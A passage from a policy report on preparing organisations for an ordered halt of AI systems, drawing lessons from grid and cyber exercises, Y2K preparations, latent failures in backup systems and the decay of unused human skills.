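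| GridEx VIII, 2025 | Make sure that coordinators and executives can keep communicating in a large emergency |

There is more than one fault here. E&E News reported that the 2017 recommendation was meant to keep E-ISAC in touch with its members in the worst emergencies, so it concerned equipment. The 2025 recommendation concerned procedures, which are cheaper to change. The industry may have fixed one problem and then found another. But ten years after GridEx III, NERC still couldn't assume that the people in charge would be able to reach each other.

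Federal emergency powers have also been a recurring topic. In December 2015, a month after GridEx III, Congress allowed the energy secretary to order emergency measures on the grid if the president declares a grid security emergency. Participants in the 2017 and 2019 executive sessions discussed how such orders would work in practice. By 2025 the dispute was over who could act against drones. A defence law signed that December gave state and local police more power to do so, but utilities still wanted to know what they could do themselves. GridEx VIII probably had little influence on the law, since it had taken place only a month earlier.

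### Did anyone carry them out?

The clearest example of an exercise leading to a repair is the Cyber Mutual Assistance Program, through which utilities lend one another specialists after a cyberattack. The industry set it up in 2016, partly because of what it learned from GridEx III. Utilities practised using it in GridEx V in 2019, according to Security Magazine. That exercise also simulated broken communication links, which made players look for alternatives and use their backup tools.

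Evidence for other repairs comes mainly from the organisers. After GridEx VII, E-ISAC's chief executive, Manny Cancel, said that lessons were of no use unless people put them into practice. Daily Energy Insider reported that E-ISAC was preparing an action plan and that some companies had already started on the recommendations. RTO Insider's *NERC* reported that officials said after GridEx VI that the lessons had helped the industry prepare for current threats. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that E-ISAC also presented the larger turnout of small and Canadian utilities in 2025 as a response to earlier recommendations.

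Swiss officials published a count of finished and unfinished recommendations after their 2014 exercise, but NERC doesn't appear to publish one. Without it, outsiders can identify a few successes but can't work out the success rate.

Cyber Storm's record is also mixed. CISA's *Cyber Storm* describes the 2010 round as the main test of a new national cyber-incident response plan and says the findings were used to refine it. The government published the full plan in December 2016, after a presidential directive called for one.

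In July 2026, CISA disclosed that it had "missed" an opportunity to write a response plan before an incident that year, and that staff had to create their instructions while responding, according to reports collected in Feedbagel's *Lessons from CISA's Cyber Incident* (2026). By then the agency and its predecessors had been running Cyber Storm for 20 years. CISA had also found that another federal agency's response plan was out of date and untested when hackers broke in, which delayed outside help, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*.

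Both cases show that a government can regularly rehearse a national crisis while individual agencies still lack a usable plan. They don't prove that exercises are ineffective, because the staff who handled these incidents may never have taken part in one. A national exercise for an AI halt could also leave organisations without usable plans if they treated taking part as a substitute for testing their own fallbacks.

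### What stays outside the exercise

None of these exercises interrupts services to the public. During GridEx VIII, the security centre at Great River Energy, a cooperative in Minnesota, coordinated simulated responses with employees and local authorities while its customers kept their power. Players can therefore say that they would send a crew to a substation without finding out whether a crew is available. Grid operators test some of their restart equipment live, but under separate rules.

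Participation is also voluntary. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, so even if every participant in GridEx VIII had been an American utility, seven out of eight would have missed it. Participants included many of the largest utilities, so the exercise covers a much larger share of customers than of utilities. But it provides little evidence about small utilities, and those that know they are badly prepared have the most reason to stay away.

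Most results are confidential. NERC and CISA publish general lessons without saying how each company performed, and the organisers of Locked Shields publicise the best teams. Secrecy keeps real attackers from learning which utilities handled an attack badly. It also makes companies more likely to admit mistakes, since regulators and customers won't hear about them. But customers can't find out how their own supplier did, as with Wall Street's Saturday test.

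### AI as attacker, tool and missing dependency

Locked Shields 2025 included "AI-driven narratives" and the defence of cloud systems, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). Dynatrace's *Inside Locked Shields 2026* includes accounts from two defenders who experimented with AI during the Partners' Run, a preparatory event in March 2026. After the main 2026 exercise, a CCDCOE representative said that its most novel cyber lesson concerned AI, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (2026).

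These rounds don't seem to have tested the loss of AI. The organisers' public accounts describe attacks on power, cloud services and communications, but no case in which participants had to carry on after losing their AI tools.

Locked Shields could fill this gap cheaply. With 16 teams, the organisers could take AI away from eight on the first day of attacks and from the other eight on the second. Each team would then have one score with AI and one without, so differences in skill between teams wouldn't distort the comparison. The attackers should keep their AI on both days, because a halt might disable the defenders' tools without reaching the copies of models on criminals' computers. If scores fell sharply without AI, a government would know to put extra security staff on duty before ordering a halt.

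### What an AI-halt exercise could borrow

Injects, the scripted messages sent to participants during an exercise, are the easiest part to copy because they let hundreds of organisations practise at once without sharing a building. In an AI-halt exercise, a hospital might receive an order to stop its AI systems. An hour later, a second message could announce that the laboratory it uses has stopped its systems too, and that results will take two days instead of two hours. A third could report that the temporary clerks it planned to hire have been hired by a bank. The hospital would then have to deal with other organisations' problems as well as its own.

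The organisers could also send some participants a forged shutdown order to test whether they can spot it, without anyone having to switch anything off. An enemy who could trick hospitals and utilities into switching off their AI could easily disrupt a country, so staff need a quick way to check that an order is real. Suppose 300 organisations receive a real order and, on another day, a forged one. If 60 ignore the real order and 45 obey the forgery, the government has to fix its system for confirming orders before it can rely on a halt.

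GridEx's executive session would suit questions that staff can't settle, such as who may order a halt, whether hospitals are exempt and who decides when AI can come back on. Holding it after the main exercise lets executives work on problems their own staff have just met. AI companies, cloud providers and the large customers who would have to cope with the halt should take part. For a halt across several countries, the joint teams in Locked Shields offer a small precedent. Ukraine teamed up with Romania and Moldova in 2026, and NATO's own specialists joined Norway and Iceland, according to NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026).

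Public after-action reports would be worth copying for AI-halt exercises, with one change. NERC's recommendations already identify who should act. A report on an AI-halt exercise could also set a deadline for each recommendation, and the next report could begin by listing which deadlines were met. Companies could remain anonymous, as they do now. The government could make participation compulsory for essential services, so that the least prepared organisations couldn't decline.

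## What did preparing for the year 2000 show?

Cyber exercises reach only the organisations that volunteer for them, but in the late 1990s governments, banks, utilities and shops in much of the world prepared for the same fault on the same date. They checked their computers, wrote plans for working without them and put extra staff on duty for one night. This effort, usually called Y2K, is the closest precedent for a whole society preparing to lose a technology. It was expensive, and people still disagree about how much of it was necessary.

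### The fault and the repairs

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained in 1998 that such programs can't tell 2000 from 1900. For example, on 31 December 1999 a pension program that subtracts years to find ages would calculate that a person born in 1930 is 99 − 30 = 69 years old. The next day it would get 0 − 30 = −30. The program might then stop, reject the record or carry on with the wrong age.

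Thousands of unrelated programs stored years as two digits, so the date change could have caused a common-cause failure across many of them. Many people also feared that chips in lifts, pumps and medical devices would fail.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a 1997 guide for federal agencies, divided the work into five phases:

1. Awareness: managers learn about the fault and put somebody in charge.
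2. Assessment: staff list every system and decide which ones the organisation can't do without.
3. Renovation: programmers repair, replace or retire the faulty systems.
4. Validation: testers check that each repaired system works, both alone and with the systems it exchanges data with.
5. Implementation: the organisation puts the repaired systems into use.

Assessment was difficult. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the head of the President's Y2K council said that no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems beforehand. The Department of Defense didn't know how many critical systems it had. Its staff traced the path that information took through each military mission, then tested all the systems on that path together. A hospital preparing for an AI halt could similarly trace a prescription from the doctor to the pharmacy and list every AI tool used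 along the way.

The share of critical systems at the largest federal agencies that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. Agencies had to report to the White House budget office every quarter, a House subcommittee graded them publicly, and Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, and agencies could rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay or pension.

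### Rehearsals and "day one"

Continuity planning was the year 2000 work most like preparing for an AI halt. Agencies had to work out which services would suffer if a system failed, choose a fallback and test it. The Pentagon required a plan for each of about 2,000 critical systems.

Engineers could trigger the date fault early by setting a clock forward. EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* describes an early trial, about seven years before 2000, in which a US missile warning system malfunctioned. Later tests were much larger, and the Pentagon alone ran 36 operational evaluations, 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large tests of connected systems.

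Companies in some industries tested their systems together. On several weekends in March and April 1999, about 400 American securities firms and exchanges processed practice trades as if the new year had arrived, a forerunner of Wall Street's yearly Saturday test. Large telephone companies jointly tested their network equipment in laboratories. Electricity companies held national drills in April and September 1999. In the April drill, they practised running the grid after losing some of their voice and data links. Of these exercises, the April drill is the most like an AI halt, because operators practised working without a tool instead of checking that it had been fixed.

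Testing also caused trouble. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a Y2K test on 29 December 1999, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

Organisations wrote "day one" plans for the night itself, listing who would be on duty, what they would check and whom they would tell. A federal Information Coordination Center, with 175 to 200 staff, worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. It assumed that each sector was "green" unless somebody reported a problem serious enough for yellow or red. The centre couldn't give orders, but many senior officials were in the building. The federal emergency agency deployed about 800 people, and for the first time emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at the same time for a single hazard.

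Other countries joined the effort late. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and the American coordinator, John Koskinen, guessed that half of them weren't sure why they had come. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had begun serious national programmes.

### What it cost

Nobody knows how much the preparations cost in total. Many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code, and some of the money went on new computers they would have bought anyway. The Senate committee collected the American and worldwide figures below. The British figure comes from *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin 2000), an article in Computer Weekly. The Australian figure is an official estimate, which the economist John Quiggin thinks may be too high (*The Y2K scare*, 2005).

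| Spending | Estimate | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | White House budget office |
| United States | $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, a consulting firm |
| Britain | £20 billion | Not stated |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation, a research firm |
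| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

The Commerce Department's figure comes to roughly $360 for every American.

### What failed

The most serious known American failure came at about 7 pm in Washington on 31 December, just after midnight Greenwich time, when a ground station stopped processing data from spy satellites. At the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on 1 January, the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, said that the interruption had lasted two to three hours and that staff had then switched to backup procedures they had planned and rehearsed. The manual method began at about half the normal output. With practice, staff raised this to about 90% over the next two days, before the automatic system returned.

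The repair itself had caused the failure. Engineers had tested the sections of the repair separately, because a complete test would have meant stopping a system that ran all day, and two sections turned out to be incompatible. At a second briefing on 13 January, the Department of Defense spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, compared the problem to mending an artificial lung while the patient is inside it. A reporter asked whether it would have been better to plan an outage and let other systems cover the gap. Bacon said he couldn't answer, but he insisted that other systems had covered the real outage with insignificant loss. If so, the loss from a planned outage would probably have been acceptable.

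The failure also shows the risk of assuming that all systems are working. The admiral who briefed the press at 9:30 that evening, two and a half hours after the failure, reported no problems because nobody had told him about it.

A computer that keeps producing plausible mistakes is harder to handle than one that stops. In Britain, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when it estimated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which depends heavily on the mother's age. According to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, 154 women were told they were at low risk when they were actually at high risk. The error lasted from 4 January to 24 May 2000. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported that staff noticed odd results but thought they were seeing a different mix of women. A routine audit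 finally found the fault, which by then had delayed further tests for some women.

Elsewhere, people mostly worked around the faults, and two organizations did so with older methods that somebody there still knew. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch computers failed, and staff dispatched officers by hand until 19 January. At the Oak Ridge nuclear weapons plant, a test on the day showed that one program could no longer send files to another, so workers carried the data on magnetic tape.

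### Was it necessary?

Few people now dispute that banks, air traffic control and similar services had to repair their critical systems. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years later, Quiggin agrees with programmers on that, but he objects to the money spent on everything else, down to checking microwave ovens. For those systems he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear.

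His best evidence is that unprepared countries did well. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Defenders of the programme answer that Italy did more than it seemed. Goodwin points out that the often-quoted budget of £1.6 million covered only the coordination office, not spending by ministries and firms. The Senate committee adds that latecomers used American tools and experience, that multinational companies repaired the systems in their local branches, and that many organisations set their computer clocks back or kept extra staff ready to work by hand.

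Quiggin isn't persuaded. He argues that if safety had required checking every device, Italy couldn't have relied on America's work, and that if relying on it was enough, Australia should have done the same. His second point is strong but limited, because somebody had to find the faults and write the tools first. Turning back the clocks also postponed some repairs that organisations still had to make.

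Small firms are the other comparison, because many did nothing to prepare and reopened without difficulty in January 2000. The President's council replied that firms don't report faults they fix quickly, and cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults before January 1, almost all unknown to the public. Quiggin thinks this supports his view, since it means that fixing faults as they appeared worked. He is probably right about small firms, but their experience is weaker evidence about a national payment system, which can't stop for an afternoon while somebody finds the fault.

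Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur that year, which implies nearly twice as many afterwards (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9). He knew of no critical failure in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But if three independent failures are expected in a year, there is still about a 5% chance of none. A quiet 1999 was therefore compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000, but it made thousands very unlikely, unless equipment that first handled the new date at midnight behaved quite differently from accounting software that had already processed dates in 2000.

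The best evidence about equipment with embedded chips came from tests. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had reduced the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Officials knew before January 1, 2000 that the wilder predictions were wrong, but most of the money had already been spent.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would save the firm some money if all went well, but would take the blame for any failure, perhaps in court. A manager who recommended checking everything could credit the checks if nothing happened. These incentives could have led firms to overspend, but they don't show that firms did. In *Y2K aftermath* (2000), Robin Guenier, a defender of the programme, compares the spending to fire insurance and calls the firms that did nothing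 lucky. But whether insurance is good value depends on its price and on how often houses burn, and the experience of Italy and the small firms suggests that serious computer failures were rare.

The evidence shows that some systems would have failed without repair, and that society would not have collapsed if organisations had left their minor systems alone. We can't tell from it how much of the $100 billion was well spent. That would have required comparing similar organisations that made different efforts and counting their failures, including those they kept quiet, which governments didn't do. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of them. In a study of the US Air Force's programme, the National Academies remarked that surprisingly little analysis followed 1 January 2000. Governments that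 prepare for an AI halt could avoid this lack of evidence by recording, before each drill, what they expect to fail and publishing afterwards what did fail.

### An AI halt has no date

Commenting on GAO's report, the White House budget office said that Y2K was much simpler than problems such as computer security because it was finite and had a fixed deadline. Governments could not postpone the date, and everyone could see whether a ministry was behind. Knowing the date also let organisations cancel holidays and put their best people on duty for that weekend, whereas an AI halt might begin without notice on a normal working day.

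A government could set its own deadline by announcing, for example, that hospitals and banks will run chosen services without AI on a particular Saturday in two years. It could also require quarterly published figures on how many have listed their AI tools and tested a fallback. This deadline would be weaker than the year 2000 one, because firms could lobby to move it. Even if they succeeded, the lists and published figures would still be useful.

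Most Y2K work went into keeping computers running, but repairing an AI system does not help its users once the authorities have switched it off. A halt programme could copy the Y2K inventories and continuity plans, though in 2000 most organisations needed those plans only briefly, if at all, and over a holiday weekend.

The bodies that coordinated the preparations also closed quickly. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the international centre planned to close the next day, and the President's council shut at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). By September, GAO was warning that the government had not kept up the same central leadership. Closing these bodies was reasonable for a fault that would not return for a century, but an inventory of AI tools would be out of date within months if people stopped maintaining it.

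## Do unused backup systems fail unnoticed?

Organisations wrote and tested their continuity plans for the year 2000 shortly before the date change, whereas a fallback for an AI halt might sit unused for ten years. People complain within minutes when equipment they use every day breaks, but a broken spare can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or an emergency requires it. Engineers call this kind of hidden fault in a standby system a latent failure.

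### Holes that nobody looks for

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, used the term more broadly. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes his distinction between active failures, which are errors or violations by frontline workers, and latent failures, which include poor management decisions and flawed designs. If a nurse gives the wrong drug, that is an active failure, while a manager's decision two years earlier to cancel the second check is a latent one. Reason later preferred "latent conditions", because such a decision may have been reasonable at the time.

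James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through when the holes in the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random. A fallback is one of these slices. While the AI system in front of it works, a hole in the fallback has no effect, so people have little reason to look for it.

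### How often is a spare broken?

Suppose hidden faults strike a fallback at a constant rate of r per year. Every T years somebody carries out a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal latent failures, and repairs whatever it finds. The chance that the fallback is still sound t years after a test is e<sup>−rt</sup>, so the chance that it is broken is 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup>. To get the average over the whole interval, we add up that chance from 0 to T and divide by T:

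average unavailability = (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> (1 − e<sup>−rt</sup>) dt = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>)/(rT)

When rT is small, the chance of a fault rises in an almost straight line from zero to rT, so it averages about rT/2. The next test brings it back to zero, and it starts rising again. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide for engineers who design safety equipment, compares the resulting graph to the teeth of a saw.

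The table uses r = 0.1, which means one hidden fault every ten years on average.

| Time between tests | Chance of being broken, on average | Chance just before a test |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One year | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Five years | 21% | 39% |
| Ten years | 37% | 63% |

An emergency can come at any point between tests, so the middle column gives the chance that the fallback will be broken when one comes. With yearly tests, the fallback is broken for about 18 days a year on average, and nobody knows which days. With a test every ten years, it is broken for nearly four of those years on average.

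At this rate, a yearly test would pass nine or ten times on average before finding a failure, which explains why managers lose patience with testing. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of a more reliable part, which would pass its yearly test for about 56 years before failing one. In an installation with 25 such parts, yearly tests would find a failure about every second year. A health authority that collects results from 25 hospitals can therefore see that testing their fallbacks is worthwhile, even though a single hospital may conclude from its own record that it is a waste of time.

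### Where the formula is too kind

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose a yearly test misses one fault in ten, perhaps because staff start the old program but never print from it. Those missed faults would occur only 0.01 times a year, but the test would never lead to their repair. Over 20 years, they alone would leave the fallback broken about 9% of the time, twice as long as all the faults the test catches.

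It also assumes that testing takes no time, which would let a company make its fallback as reliable as it liked by testing more often. But course notes from the University of Pisa point out that a system constantly under test is never available. If each test put the fallback out of use for a day, monthly tests would make it unavailable for about 3.3% of the year and hidden faults would add 0.4%, for a total of 3.7%. The total would be 5.1% with yearly tests and more than 14% with weekly tests. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, testing can also create faults, either by introducing defects that cause a failure later or because staff reconnect equipment wrongly afterwards.

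Nobody knows the failure rate r precisely either. The 61508 Association warns that the failure rates of similar parts can easily vary by a factor of three in either direction, depending on where they are installed. With yearly tests, the chance that the fallback in the table has failed unnoticed could therefore be anywhere from under 2% to about 14%.

The most serious problem is common-cause failure, where one fault disables several backups at once. Two independent backups, each tested once a year on the same day, would both be broken only about 0.3% of the time. If one fault in ten disables both, the figure rises to about 0.75%, and shared faults account for two-thirds of it. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three sensors, of which two must work, the same one-in-ten assumption makes shared faults responsible for about 87% of the unavailability. Adding another backup of the same kind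 would barely help. The 61508 Association recommends testing one backup halfway between tests of the other. When a test finds a fault, engineers immediately check the other backup for it, which halves the time a shared fault can stay hidden.

### Emergency diesels at nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants have some of the best records of how standby machines perform. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so each plant keeps generators, usually diesel, in case the grid fails. According to *Item B-56*, a document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, diesel generators at US plants in the late 1970s started on only about 94% of attempts, when the goal for new plants was 99%. Regulators proposed testing each generator at least monthly, and more often if it had failed twice in its last 20 starts.

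The diesels now start far more reliably. The yearly counts in *System Study* (Ma, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the regulator, add up to 301 failures to start in 113,071 attempts between 1998 and 2024. That is about 0.27%, compared with 6% in the 1970s. Testing doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the regulator also paid for a study of why diesels failed, and plants had to fix the causes. The older and newer records may also define a failure differently.

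A diesel can also fail after it starts. The same counts show another 320 failures in the first hour, out of 98,605 attempts, and then about one failure for every thousand hours of running. A diesel that has to run for 24 hours would therefore fail about 2.9% of the time. Four-fifths of that risk comes after the first hour, so a test that stops once the engine is running would miss most of it.

More than 95% of the starts in these records are tests, and the tests were a fair guide to real emergencies, at least for machines that staff start in much the same way in both. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) reports that between 2003 and 2022 the diesels had to start 597 times because a plant's safety equipment had really lost power. None failed, though the overall record implied one or two failures. In 5,346 hours of running under those conditions there were four failures, against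 about six expected. Tests were also the most common way staff discovered faults. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, for example, a diesel tripped during a routine test after foreign material caused a cylinder to fail, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Finding such faults early matters because reviewers judged that staff could not have recovered the diesel in 14 failures out of 15.

These engines start about 18 times a year each, so a failure rate of 0.27% per start implies roughly 0.05 hidden faults per engine a year. If plants tested them only once a year, nearly 5% of the tests would fail. This rough calculation assumes that faults develop while the engine stands idle. Some come from the strain of starting, and less frequent testing would not make those more likely.

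Plants have more than one diesel generator, so faults that can disable several at once matter here too. The regulator keeps a database of these faults. In *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights*, Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton (2003) reviewed the cases from 1980 to 2000 to learn why they happen and how to prevent them.

### New York's hospitals in Hurricane Sandy

On 29 October 2012 Hurricane Sandy flooded the hospitals along Manhattan's East River. NYU Langone Medical Center lost its normal power and then its backup, and had to evacuate all 215 patients. Staff pumped oxygen by hand for some who were critically ill, according to ProPublica's *Why Do Hospitals Generators Keep Failing?*

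After Hurricane Irene the year before, the hospital spent several million dollars on flood protection, relied on generators on the roof and built a flood-resistant house for the fuel pumps. But ProPublica's *NYU's Backup System Undone by Key Part in Flooded Basement* reported that part of the circuitry that distributes the generators' electricity was still in the basement. The university blamed a different part. Bob Berne, its executive vice president for health, told Washington Square News (2012), the student newspaper, that the fuel tanks shut down when water surrounded them, and that the city's building code had required the fuel pumps to be in the basement. In both accounts, the generators depended on equipment below the flood line.

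Nearby Bellevue Hospital had to evacuate more than 700 patients, according to NPR (2012). It too had responded to Irene, by putting its basement fuel pumps in flood-resistant chambers, as CBS News' *What caused generators to fail at NYC hospitals?* reported. Millions of gallons of water came in through the loading docks. The water knocked out the fuel pumps, all 32 lifts, the medical gas systems and the computers, among other systems, according to Retrofit's *Learning from Facilities Impacted by Sandy*. The hospital was out of service for three months.

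An ordinary generator test would not have found these faults. Before the storm, Mayor Michael Bloomberg said that city health teams were at the hospitals making sure the generators worked and had fuel. Both hospitals also held an accreditation that requires them to manage alone for 96 hours. After generators failed in the 2003 blackout, a city task force had recommended stricter testing standards, but a generator whose fuel pump or switchgear would be below sea level in a storm would still have passed a stricter test on a dry day. Engineers could have found the faults much more cheaply by following the path from the fuel tank to the ward on a building plan and asking what would happen to each part if the basement flooded.

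### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and share code. Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair a copy of its main database deleted files on the wrong server. He noticed within a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes were left, according to GitLab's notes from that night.

GitLab then found that its nightly database export had been failing because the export program was built for an older version of the database software, and that the store meant to hold the exports was empty. The system had sent emails about the errors, but the mail server rejected them, so nobody had read them. The best surviving copy was about six hours old, and it existed only because an engineer had happened to make one by hand that afternoon for other work. Without it, GitLab might have had to restore a copy as much as a day old. *Postmortem of database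 outage of January 31* (GitLab, 2017) estimates that users lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, though the code survived.

InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) describes how small problems, from spam to a tired engineer, combined to cause an outage. The outage fits Reason's model, with one active failure and several latent ones behind it. It is also a clear case of a fault that a test would have caught, because a single attempt to restore the previous night's backup onto a spare machine would have revealed an empty folder.

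### South Korea's government data centre

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs many of the South Korean government's computer systems. Contractors were moving lithium batteries to the basement because the centre considered them a fire risk in the computer rooms. State auditors later concluded that unregistered firms had done the work without fully cutting the power, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

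The fire at a South Korean government data centre disrupted the post, the 119 emergency call service and public warnings (Lee, 2025, *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*). Only 4.3% of the centre's servers had a disaster-recovery system, and none of the 96 systems that burned did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The government also gave up on recovering G-Drive, the online storage where some 750,000 officials kept their work. G-Drive had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.

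Full recovery took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), and the auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the centre's own estimate of 59.7 billion. Part of the delay came from the centre's 2025 manual, which set no target times for recovery, so staff began with the most heavily damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 systems that should have come first, 12 took more than three weeks to recover.

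There was no standby system to break, so most of this was not a latent failure in the engineer's sense. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government had chosen to concentrate on copying data and had kept a cheaper level of disaster recovery. In Reason's terms, that decision was the latent condition, and a list of what would take over from each system would have exposed it without any test. Unlike the list, a drill would have made staff ask which system to restore first, even if they had only tried to restore two on paper.

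The centre had also refused a fire-safety inspection five months earlier, saying the server rooms were a security zone. That inspection could not have caught the unregistered firms, because the centre did not sign the battery contract until June.

### A fallback can break while nobody touches it

Diesel generators fail because they corrode and their seals dry out, but a fallback for an AI halt would more often break because the systems around it change while it stays the same. A hospital might move its patient records to a new format that its old scheduling program can't read. The program's licence might lapse, or the supplier might stop fixing it and the security team might remove it from the network. This is an inference from how software ages, and the direct evidence for it is individual cases rather than measured rates. GitLab's export program stopped working when the company upgraded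 its database but not the program. The BBC published its Domesday Project, a survey of Britain, in 1986 on laser discs that needed a special player and computer. By 2002 so few working machines were left that researchers had to write software imitating them to rescue the contents.

Each thing a backup system depends on adds to the chance that it will fail. Suppose the old scheduling program needs ten things to stay as they are, among them the login system, the printers and the format of the patient list, and each has a 3% chance per year of changing in a way that breaks the program. The combined failure rate r is then about 0.3 a year, which gives a 26% chance that the program no longer works after one year and 78% after five. The 3% is invented, but any such rate makes failure more likely over time. An organisation that redesigns its work around AI will also change more of those ten things,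 and faster, than one that keeps working the same way.

Many organisations would also lose their fallbacks together. A supplier that withdraws an old program withdraws it for every customer on the same day, so a health ministry can't treat 200 hospitals that use the same program as having 200 independent fallbacks. Spacing out the tests would help, as it does for diesels. If twelve hospitals with the same program each test it once a year, each in a different month, and share the results, a shared fault stays hidden for a month at most.

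A fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to test for this kind of fault, however. Whoever changes the records system knows that day that the fallback may have broken, so staff could find the fault before the upgrade was finished if they had to run the fallback on the new data as its last step. The same reasoning led to calls for retesting black-start units after any change to their settings. Scheduled tests would still be necessary because changes also happen outside the organisation, and because the people who run the fallback may lose their skills even if every program works.

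The ability to shut down a data centre in an emergency is also a standby system, because it depends on passwords, telephone numbers and contracts that nobody uses in an ordinary week. If the shutdown system and the hospital's backup each had an independent 4.8% chance of being broken, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one was broken.

Regular use is the surest way to find hidden faults in a backup system. If a hospital schedules one clinic with its old program every working day, staff will discover a fault the next morning, when someone can't print a list.

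## Do people lose the skills a fallback needs?

A hospital can keep its old scheduling program in working order and still be unable to use it. The clerks who knew the program may have forgotten it, newer clerks may never have learned it, or the hospital may no longer employ enough clerks. Practice helps people who have forgotten a skill, but it doesn't solve a shortage of staff.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

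A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 comparisons of how well people performed a skill before and after a period without practice. On average, performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations. A fall of one standard deviation would put an average trainee below 84% of the group's original scores.

In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis using research from the same period, but only for skills that involve movement, such as operating equipment. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, and Tatel's figures are for accuracy.

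| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Movement skills (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Over a year | 1.27 | 2.51 |

The figures are uneven because each row covers different tasks and some rows include very few studies. Only three of Arthur's comparisons covered more than a year, and only two of Tatel's covered 91 to 180 days. Both analyses show large skill losses after six months.

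Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and larger losses in accuracy (1.02) than in speed (0.33). The larger loss on mental tasks is a problem for an AI halt because AI mostly replaces mental work. If a clerk makes more mistakes but still works at the usual speed, the mistakes may go unnoticed for a while.

Tatel then added newer research, for a total of 457 sources. In the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Results varied widely, and the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the differences in accuracy results. Wang's meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and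 no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as Swift and others found by experimenting on themselves. Swift, one of the earliest to do so, taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days. In an AI halt that lasted for weeks, most of the harm from forgetting would therefore occur in the first days.

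Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a good model for a fallback skill because many people train for it but rarely use it. CPR skills often fade within three months, according to *Part 12* (2025), the American Heart Association's guidelines on teaching resuscitation. In *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge*, 63% of 57 trainees performed one-person CPR well just after the course, but only 16% did six months later. Yet 97% could still give breaths with a bag and mask, slightly more than at the end of the course. By contrast, the pooled trials in *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* suggest that schoolchildren retain CPR skills for at least two to four months, and the later declines were not statistically significant.

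### Pilots who supervise an autopilot

Most people who use AI at work leave only part of the job to a machine. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they remembered procedures much less well.

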